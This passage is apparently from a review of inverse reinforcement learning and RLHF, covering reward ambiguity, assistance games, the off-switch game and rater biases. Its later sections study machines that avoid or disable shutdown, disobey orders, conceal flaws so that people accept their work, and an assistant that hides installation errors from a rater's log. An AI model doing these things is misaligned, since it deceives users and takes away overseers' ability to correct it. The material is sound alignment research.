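Watching the expert at two discount factors can be enough to predict their behaviour at all others. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments in which some action commutes with every other, meaning that taking the two actions in either order gives the same chances of ending up in each state. "Stay" is such an action in the original two rooms, so an observer who saw the expert at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 could predict their choices at any γ.

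Economists have studied the same question for policy changes. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives conditions under which every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction about behaviour or welfare.

In the two-room example, the shaped reward still predicts the expert's behavior after one kind of change but not after another. Suppose someone introduces a toll of 0.6 for each step in B. Under the true reward, B is now worth only 0.4 more than A, and a softmax expert with β = 1 picks the better action 59% of the time. An analyst who subtracts the toll from the shaped rewards 0, 9, 0 and −9 predicts the same 59%, because the shaping still cancels. Now suppose instead that a subsidy doubles every reward the expert receives in B. Under the true reward, the expert picks the better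 action 86% of the time in both rooms. The shaped rewards become 0, 9, 0 and −18, and the analyst predicts 71% in A and nearly 100% in B.

The tax on new cars in Rawat and Rust's Danish example is like the toll if economists know how much drivers value a given sum of money. A change in how quickly cars wear out would alter the dynamics, and the candidate rewards might then predict different choices.

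### Inferring the reward with the new environment in mind

Analysts usually infer a reward from the old environment, then treat it as correct when planning in the new one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that solving the inference and planning problems together can reduce the error. Its example is a car company that records drivers on a closed test track and wants a policy for city streets.

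In the two-step procedure, an error in solving the equations for the old environment causes a proportional error in the new plan. The joint procedure removes this proportional effect by letting the equations for the new environment influence the estimate for the old one. Near the correct solution, the remaining effect shrinks faster than the error itself. Errors from limited data about the two environments' dynamics remain under both procedures. The joint procedure also needs records from the old environment that cover the situations that matter in the new one, so records from a test track without junctions wouldn't be enough for roads that have them. Hao and colleagues report that experiments with a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with their analysis.

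The joint procedure makes better use of limited data, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. With unlimited data, both procedures reach the same answer, which need not be the true reward. Hao and colleagues still need an anchor action or a known average reward in each state. In the two rooms, wrongly anchoring "stay" at 0 gives rewards of 0, 9, 0 and −9 under either procedure, and after the swap the agent still presses "move" forever.

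### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing rewards number by number is a poor way to tell whether they will lead to the same actions. Skalse and Abate's scale from 0 to 1 comes from a family of measures called STARC, for standardised reward comparison. These measures remove the part of each reward that comes from shaping or redistribution, rescale what is left to a standard size, and measure the distance between the results. Skalse and Abate explain that this is equivalent to measuring the angle between the two rewards as rankings of policies, and that the distance puts both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case regret.

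Whether a change to the reward counts as shaping depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, so the distance between two rewards does too. For rewards on states and actions, using Euclidean distance, the true reward and the reward 0, 9, 0, −9 are 0 apart in the original rooms and 0.88 apart in the swapped version. The true reward and the reward 0, −9, 2, 11 are 0 apart at γ = 0.9 and 1 apart at γ = 0.5.

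An older measure, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), doesn't need the dynamics (Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, 2020). It removes shaping by subtracting averages over a chosen distribution of states and actions, then calculates a distance from how strongly the two rewards correlate over a chosen set of transitions. The distance depends on that set. Between the true reward and 0, 9, 0, −9, it is 0 if the set includes only transitions that occur in the original rooms, but 0.91 if it includes every combination of room, action and next room equally often. Someone who plans to use a reward elsewhere should therefore include transitions that the expert never made.

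Researchers can measure the error of an inferred reward directly only when they know the true reward, which is available only in simulations. With a real person, they can still use the measures to compare two candidate rewards. If both explain the person's behaviour equally well but are far apart under the new environment's dynamics, the data aren't enough to determine what to do in that environment.

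### Training a fresh agent on the reward

A more direct test is to train a new agent on the reward and see what the agent does. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to rewards that a program had learned from comparisons between pairs of short recordings of behaviour. Researchers normally judge such a reward by how well an agent does when it trains on the reward while the program is still revising it. McKinney and colleagues froze the finished reward and trained a second agent on it from scratch.

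McKinney and colleagues ran one of their tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the first agent trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer training improved the first agent, but the new agents performed worse. The researchers suspect that a well-trained first agent produces recordings of mostly good running, so the reward gives poor guidance to a new agent that still has to get from falling over to running.

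Another task had two rooms joined by a small doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents rarely went outside, so the data included little from the outer room, and the learned reward sometimes had high values there by accident. Some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five separately trained networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first, because averaging lowered the accidental peaks. The comparisons in both tasks came from a formula applied to the true reward, not from people. In the two-room task, training the first agent for longer made no significant difference, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general.

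A method that corrects flawed rewards using feedback has since had mixed results on this test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new agents trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agents used during the correction had. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps, so the reward is safe to use only with a particular amount of optimisation.

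Training a new agent in the old environment would not reveal the flaw in the reward of 0, 9, 0 and −9, because any new agent would go to B and stay there. To reveal it, we have to train the new agent in the swapped rooms or a similar environment.

### Features that only accompany what the expert wants

Even a state-only reward can fail if the new environment contains situations that the old one didn't. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. A reward for being at the right-hand end depends only on the state, so Fu and colleagues' restriction allows it, and the two goals lead to different behavior only when the coin is elsewhere.

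*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) looks for errors in learned rewards by examining the rewards themselves with saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a program's output. In one small grid world, a map suggested that the learned reward depended only on the picture after each step, although the true reward also depended on the picture before it. The learned reward closely matched the true one in its training environment, but in another environment it gave significantly different values and would have attracted an agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

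Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that these errors got worse when irrelevant features correlated with good outcomes, when the stated preferences contained mistakes, and when information about the state was missing. An agent that maximised a mistaken reward tended to move into situations unlike those in the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. A high score on the learned reward therefore doesn't show that the agent is doing what people wanted.

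Suppose room B in the original example had a lamp. A reward for being near the lamp would fit everything the expert did, and a new agent trained on it would behave perfectly, even in the swapped version. Moving the lamp to room A would show whether the agent was seeking the lamp or room B. To find out which one the expert wanted, someone would have to watch the expert again with the lamp in room A.

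## Deciding what to do while several rewards remain possible

A machine may have to act while several candidate rewards remain possible. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into those that commit to one reward that fits, those that guard against the worst case among the candidates, and those that minimise the average loss across them. A machine that works alongside a person can also ask that person or let them overrule it.

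In the swapped version of the two rooms, "stay" takes the machine from A to B and "move" leaves it in A. Suppose the machine starts in A and assigns equal probability to two rewards. The true one gives 1 per step in B. The shaped one gives 9 for pressing "move" in A and −9 for pressing it in B.

| Plan from A | Return, true reward | Return, shaped reward | Plain average | Average after rescaling |
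|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "move" for ever | 0 | 90 | 45 | 0.50 |
| Go to B and stay | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| Press "move" once, then go to B and stay | 8.1 | 9 | 8.55 | 0.64 |

Committing to one candidate takes the least computation, since the machine has to find only one reward and one plan. It is also safe in the environment where the expert acted, if the behaviour model is right. After the swap, it gives an equal chance of 9 or 0. Lazzati and Metelli call such methods "best-case" because they work if the chosen reward happens to be the expert's, and cite several experiments in which these methods generalised badly.

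### Averaging over the candidates

A machine can instead choose the plan with the highest expected return, weighting each candidate reward by its probability. This is the same as planning with the mean reward. In this example, the mean rewards for "stay" and "move" are 0 and 4.5 in A, and 0.5 and −4 in B. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that this is the best policy for a machine that will learn nothing more about the reward. The proof takes the probabilities and the units of reward as given.

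If the machine simply averages the candidate rewards, pressing "move" for ever scores 45 and going to B scores 4.5, so it stays in A and gets nothing under the true reward. The shaped candidate decides the result because the two plans' scores differ ten times as much under it as under the true reward. The machine would go to B only if it were more than 91% sure of the true reward. Raising B's shaping potential from 10 to 1,000 produces a candidate that fits the expert equally well and gives a reward of 900 for each press of "move" in A. That candidate would keep the machine in A even if its probability were only 1 in 1,000.

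Rescaling each candidate so that its worst return is 0 and its best is 1 reverses the order. The worst plan under the shaped reward is to go back and forth between the rooms, with a return of −42.6, so going to B and staying there scores 0.32 under that reward. It scores 1 under the true reward, for an average of 0.66. Pressing "move" for ever scores 0 under one reward and 1 under the other, for an average of 0.50.

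The expert's behaviour doesn't show which scale is right, even for a softmax expert with a known β, because both candidates predict the same odds in the original rooms and the stakes differ between them only after the swap. Rescaling also has the drawback of giving a candidate under which the person hardly cares what happens as much weight as one under which they care a great deal.

### Reward centroids

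Lazzati and Metelli average all the rewards that fit the expert's behavior, which gives the centroid of the set. The set is unbounded, so they first have to bound it. The usual choice lets each reward take any value from −1 to 1 with equal probability. They prove that this seemingly neutral prior makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has observed the expert. They instead bound the values of states and the gaps in value between actions, which removes the bias in the environment where the expert acts.

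Up to a change of scale, the centroid is then one of the rewards that contain only a copy of the expert's policy, so this way of averaging leads back to imitation. For an optimal expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid gives 1 for that action and 0 for every other action in the states the expert visits. For either kind of noisy expert, it is the matching log-probability reward.

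In the swapped rooms, the optimal expert's centroid gives 1 for "move" in A and 1 for "stay" in B. Pressing "move" forever is worth 10 and going to B is worth 9, so the machine again stays in A. The centroids for noisy experts lead to the same plan. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where the arrow actions worked in reverse, an agent that planned with the centroid also tried to replay the expert's actions as far as it could.

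Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that log-probability rewards can fail in new environments, but defend the centroid as the choice that minimises average error when nobody can justify a further assumption. The result still depends on which rewards go into the average. If the machine averaged only rewards that depend on the room, every reward that fits an optimal expert would rank B at least as high as A, and the machine would go to B.

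### Guarding against the worst candidate

A cautious machine can choose the plan with the highest worst-case return across the candidate rewards. In the swapped rooms, that plan is a compromise, pressing "move" once and then going to B for good. It is worth 8.1 under the true reward and 9 under the shaped one, while each of the other two plans in the table could earn nothing. The rule needs no probabilities, and it protects against a disaster under one candidate that an average might outweigh with large gains under others.

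But choosing the plan with the best worst case does require the candidate rewards to share a zero point. If we subtract 10 from the shaped reward at every step, it still ranks all plans in the same order, but it is now the worst case whatever the machine does. The machine then optimises only the shaped reward and presses "move" for ever.

Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem, because regret compares each plan with the best one under the same reward. The chosen plan still depends on the units, however. In the swapped rooms, this rule makes the machine press "move" 23 times before going to B, which leaves a true return of only 0.8. Lazzati and Metelli add that the worst regret is infinite unless someone limits the size of the rewards, that the effect of any given limit is unclear, and that the best plan is generally hard to compute. If every reward and its reverse remain possible,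 no plan can bring the largest regret below half of the worst possible regret.

### Inverse reward design

Designers who write a reward by hand usually have particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as a definition of it. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the designer knows the true reward only implicitly. The robot assumes that the designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

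P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

Here w is the list of true weights, φ̃ lists the feature totals that the written reward would lead a robot to collect in training, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing the written reward. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible w. If the designer wrote 0, 9, 0 and −9 in the original two rooms, the robot would assign the same probability to the true reward as to the written one, provided it started with no preference between them.

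Computing this exactly is too slow because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. One shortcut is to work out how a robot would behave in training under the written reward, then run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if β people had demonstrated that behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, so the designer never thinks about lava, which covers 5% of the test map. A robot that optimises the written reward as given may drive through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot accounts for the fact that any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. It then plans for the worst of the rewards it infers are likely, and so avoids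 the lava.

In a second test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified.

The hardest tests removed the lava detector and gave the robot 50 numbers describing each square. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these numbers, inverse reward design did about as well as before. Both the literal robot and inverse reward design did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program could mistake lava for the target. Inverse reward design had to find weights on the 50 numbers that matched the training behaviour, and also work out how uncertain those weights were. This was harder because the behaviour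 came from planning on the classified squares, and the classification isn't a weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

The worst-case rule also needs a zero point for reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the best gave the average features from training a reward of zero, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training map. If the starting square is the zero point, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

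### Asking, teaching and learning together

Whether a question is worth asking can also depend on the scale. Suppose asking takes one step, during which the machine stays in A and earns nothing. By plain averaging, asking and then following the right reward is worth 0.9 × 49.5 = 44.55, slightly less than the 45 from pressing "move" immediately. On the rescaled measure, asking is worth 0.92, more than the 0.66 from the best plan without asking.

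Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning makes questions and answers part of the problem by treating it as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies two assumptions of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning that the game drops: that the robot only watches, and that the expert acts as if nobody needed to learn from them. The robot's goal is always to increase the person's reward, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it makes coffee for them and doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

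In this game, the demonstration that teaches the robot best sometimes earns the person less reward than another they could have given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who makes two office supplies while a robot watches, after which the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then infer that staples are better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 in the demonstration, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

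They also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. In an expert demonstration, the robot went to the best area and stayed there, while in a teaching demonstration it also visited the second-best one. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots that learned from teaching demonstrations earned significantly more reward than those that learned from expert ones. They still interpreted the demonstrations as ordinary expert behaviour, so the gain came entirely from the person's choice of what to show. This implies that real users may break the expert assumption on purpose.

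### Why an uncertain machine accepts correction

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this framework to a robot that is considering an action worth an unknown amount U to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The gain from waiting is

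Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the robot's expectation and π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U. A rational person allows it when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that either sign is possible.

Suppose the robot believes there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a rational person's decision is worth 6 on average, because the person will block the action if it is harmful. The robot accepts the off switch because the person's decision provides information about the reward, not because it has a built-in wish to obey.

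Waiting for a person's decision is worth less if the person can make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so this robot defers as long as e is below 40%. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good defers only if e is below 1%. Sometimes we want a robot not to defer. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

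Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then not know which action to propose. In a version where the robot gets a noisy signal of the person's preferences, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

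### When the machine stops deferring

The argument for deference therefore weakens as the machine learns. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the person's preferences from them. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is right, the robot does better on average by acting on its inferences than by following every order. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are best for the person.

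A robot with a wrong model can be just as confident and do harm. In simulations, a robot whose model omitted some features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, and it still ended up doing better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

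They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that order. For a robot that uses the preferences that best explain the order, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This test improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

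But the test wouldn't catch every error. Suppose a person in the swapped rooms hasn't noticed the swap and presses "move" in A five times in a row. A softmax expert with β = 1 and the true reward would press "move" 29% of the time, while one with the shaped reward would press it almost every time. A machine that started at even odds would then assign the shaped reward a probability of 99.8%. It would be wrong because both candidates assume that the person knows what the buttons do.

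### Errors in the machine itself

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a programming error. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one machine in ten, a sign error changes the −50 to 54. That machine always takes the risky action, whatever the person orders. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the machine could ever gain. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates a lower expected reward from obeying it.

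If the programmers hard-wire the machine to shut down on command, the average result rises to 0.9, but this fails if the machine can avoid the state in which the switch works. Rewarding shutdown could make it shut down even when the machine is working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down is fragile, because even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch would lead the machine to avoid it.

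These machines don't contradict the off-switch theorem, because it assumes that a machine's beliefs are correct and theirs are not. But Carey argues that an off switch is meant for cases where something else has failed. He also describes an error that wouldn't be caught by testing how well the model predicts the person's actions. If the machine's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, it will predict the person's choices perfectly but may take the bad action every time. He instead proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, in a machine that has no reason to disable it. He thinks such a machine is feasible but doesn't design one.

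Other critics have shown that a machine can go wrong even when it predicts people accurately, if it interprets their choices as those of an ideal player. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when choosing between two options, but picks C most often when offered all three. The machine has narrowed the best option down to B or C, and offering all three carries a small penalty, so it offers only B and C. The person picks B, and the machine then assigns a high probability to B being best. If someone gives up on a puzzle that they couldn't solve without a hint, the machine may conclude that they didn't want to solve it, and never offer a hint.

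Manipulation is the most worrying case. Suppose a machine can build a house and hide its flaws, and an ideal player would notice the flaws and reject the house. Real people miss the flaws and accept it, so a machine that treats them as ideal players infers that they like to be deceived. More observations of the same kind would strengthen that conclusion. To avoid this error, the machine would have to use knowledge of human psychology to interpret people's choices, which brings back the problem of choosing a behaviour model.

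### Treating actions as signals

Recent work on these games, now usually called assistance games, shows that a robot can become impossible to correct without any programming error. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants a shape that needs the next block at the side. Under the robot's model, the person may instead want an L-shape, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

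The person places a block at the side. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner reasons that someone who wanted the L-shape would have done this half the time, and someone who wanted the other shape would always have done it. If b is the probability that the robot first gave to the correct shape, it now gives

2b / (1 + b).

For b = 0.3, this is 0.46, so the robot still assigns a higher probability to the L-shape and puts its block on top, which completes the L. If the person had placed their block on top instead, the robot would have completed the L by placing one at the side. Whenever b is below one third, the person can't get the shape they want, however rational the robot assumes they are.

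Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person knows it is watching and chooses actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the L-shape could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so the robot infers the other shape from a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, this reasoning reveals the person's goal in a single move and gives the best possible joint strategy. Their block-building tests supported the theory. Assistance games in general still take too much computation for a robot to solve while it works.

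Earlier researchers objected that such a robot may be more sensitive to a wrong assumption about whether the person is trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even if the assumption is wrong, the robot responds more to what the person does, so the person has more control over the result. But the person has to know how to use that control. Someone who wanted the L-shape but placed a block at the side out of habit could end up with the wrong shape.

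## Inferring preferences from people's comparisons of AI answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn what people want through a simpler exchange than an assistance game. They show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high scores. The rater takes the place of the expert, and the scores are inferred rewards, so RLHF also has the problems of inverse reinforcement learning.

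### What comparisons leave open

RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(βr(a)) / [exp(βr(a)) + exp(βr(b))].

This is a softmax expert choosing between two items, so the choices again reveal only differences in reward, multiplied by β.

Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the differences between those rewards. Suppose one prompt asks for a poem and another for tax advice. If rewards of 2 and 1 for two poems and 2 and 1 for two pieces of advice fit the raters' choices, then so do 2 and 1 for the poems and 102 and 101 for the advice. The raters' choices therefore leave an unknown constant in the rewards for each prompt. This does no harm while users choose the prompts, because the model only has to choose among answers to the prompt it gets. But an assistant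 that had learned the second set of rewards and could steer the conversation might push every user towards asking for tax advice.

Comparisons between different starting points would determine these constants. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, cite a proof that if a softmax rater with a known β compares all possible sequences of events, the choices determine the total reward of every sequence up to one constant. In the two-room example, a rater could compare starting in B and staying there with starting in A and moving to B. Under the true reward, these are worth 10 and 9, so a rater with β = 1 chooses the first 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward of 0, 9, 0 and −9, they are worth 0 and 9, so the rater almost always chooses the second. Watching a softmax expert in the original rooms could never distinguish these two rewards.

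If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards is unknown too. That scale matters in RLHF because developers usually penalise the language model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the penalty has a weight of 1. If the better answer's reward is higher by 1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is to give that answer 73% of the time. If its reward is higher by 10, the model should give it almost always.

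### How a rater's mistake becomes a learned value

The Bradley–Terry model allows for random errors by raters, but when raters err in the same direction, the error becomes part of the reward. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller. If three-quarters of raters choose the impossible answer, the model with β = 1 gives it a reward log 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than that of the right answer.

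Horter and colleagues simulated biased raters on about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases. The raters chose the biased answer in three comparisons out of four. Before training, the small language model Mistral-7B gave the right answer 42.4% of the time. After RLHF with a fixed β, it did so only 1.8% of the time, far less often than the raters had chosen it. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whichever answer scores highest, even if the raters were divided.

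### Raters who want different things

Careful raters can mislead a reward model too, if they disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of the users who give feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If this information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the rest, its average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so the chatbot should include it. But an answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons, and the reward model scores that answer 1.4 below one that leaves it out.

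An 80% preference for one answer indicates how strongly a single softmax rater prefers it, but in a pool of raters it may indicate only how many of them prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can in general recover the average value raters place on an answer from such pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data, because each choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much.

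If raters compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry recovers the ranking by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. This matches the ranking by average value when opinions are spread in the same way for every option. Otherwise, it tends to give too little weight to strong feelings. That hurts the low-income students, though Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that favoring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting what they want.

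One proposed reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. It was tested on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no label showing which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A version that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% instead of 68.2%. Using the bottom of the range helps because an answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range of scores, so its lowest scores are low.

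### Attention and default choices

Raters may also miss a difference that matters to them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this with the formula

log-odds = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would find after careful thought. The multiplier β now measures how much attention gets through in that particular comparison, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. Suppose raters prefer answer a to answer b 55% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.2. Very different explanations fit:

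| Explanation | η | β | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are almost equally good | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| a is much better, but the difference is hard to notice | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| a is worse, but longer | 0.7 | 0.5 | −1 |

Standard reward modelling assumes the first. Xing argues that the second matters most for safety, because a fluent answer can be subtly misleading.

Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. Any rewards and levels of attention β fit the observed choices perfectly if the default η for each pair is set to the observed log-odds minus βΔ, where Δ is the difference in reward between the two answers. If β = 0 for every pair, the rater's choices don't depend on reward, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores the reward it receives. Ruling out defaults still doesn't determine the rewards. If attention can vary from pair to pair,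 any rewards that order each pair as the majority did will fit.

Low attention also makes each choice less informative. In the second row of the table, a fully attentive rater would choose answer a 98% of the time, so one comparison would usually be enough. At β = 0.05, a majority vote needs about 270 comparisons to be right 95% of the time.

If attention is the same for every comparison, it only rescales the rewards. Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters prefer the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of attention levels, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%, because the flaw in C is easy to see next to B. A wins 60% across its comparisons and B wins 64%, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first.

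Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, no set of scores, with one score per model, fitted the results. Scores could not represent 4.2% of the pattern, compared with an average of 2.5% expected by chance. The misfit is small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. Xing adds that either uneven attention or the pooling of different people and prompts could cause it.

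Recording how long people take to choose, as well as what they choose, might help. In Xing's data, 25 people judging which of two bars was closer to a target angle took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, while single choices gave almost none. But judging an angle is simpler than judging an essay, and the data don't show whether response times would work as well for essays.

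### Adjusting the rationality parameter for each response

Horter and colleagues also look beyond the choices themselves. They ask a language model to act as a judge and estimate D, the probability that the answer a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(θ − D))],

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Suppose three raters choose the impossible answer about Linda and one chooses the right answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the impossible answer scores 1.1 higher. With the adjusted values, the right answer scores 3.6 higher, because one trusted choice outweighs three suspect ones.

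The adjusted method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy to 67.6% on the same 3-to-1 biased data that had reduced it to 1.8%. Accuracy was 82.7% when biased and unbiased choices were equally common, and 53.5% when biased ones were five times as common.

The judge in effect overrules the raters, so the method can only be as good as the judge. Accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β on all 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher on the four types where the judge did little better than guessing. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because on some types it consistently picked the wrong side.

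Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a program decide what people really prefer risks paternalism. They defend their approach by saying that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. This is a normative assumption, which is easy to accept for a probability puzzle with a right answer but much harder to accept for a rater who likes flattering replies.

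### Raters who see only part of the work

Sometimes a rater reasons well but doesn't know what the AI did. Lang and colleagues consider an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the rater sees. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the log shows the error and −6 if it doesn't, because a hidden fault is harder to fix. Making no attempt is worth 0. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant tried nothing, so the expected value is −0.6. With β = 1, the rater has a 99% chance of preferring the empty log to one that shows an error. RLHF then rewards the assistant for hiding the error, which leaves the user worse off.

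Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an assistant gives up real value so that its work doesn't look worse than it is. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same log, and the behaviour RLHF favours is not truly the best, then that behaviour involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

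An analyst who knows what the rater believes after seeing each log can correct for those beliefs, but some ambiguity may remain. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The ratings therefore determine only the average reward for these two outcomes, weighted by the rater's beliefs, just as Zurcher's decisions revealed only the average loss from an old engine. The reward for succeeding with errors suppressed could be extremely high if the reward for succeeding without suppressing them is low enough to keep the average the same, and an assistant with those rewards would still suppress errors. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour. The corrected version found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

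### Inferring a language model's own objective

An auditor may want to know what objective a language model learned in training. Here the model is the expert, and its answers are the behaviour.

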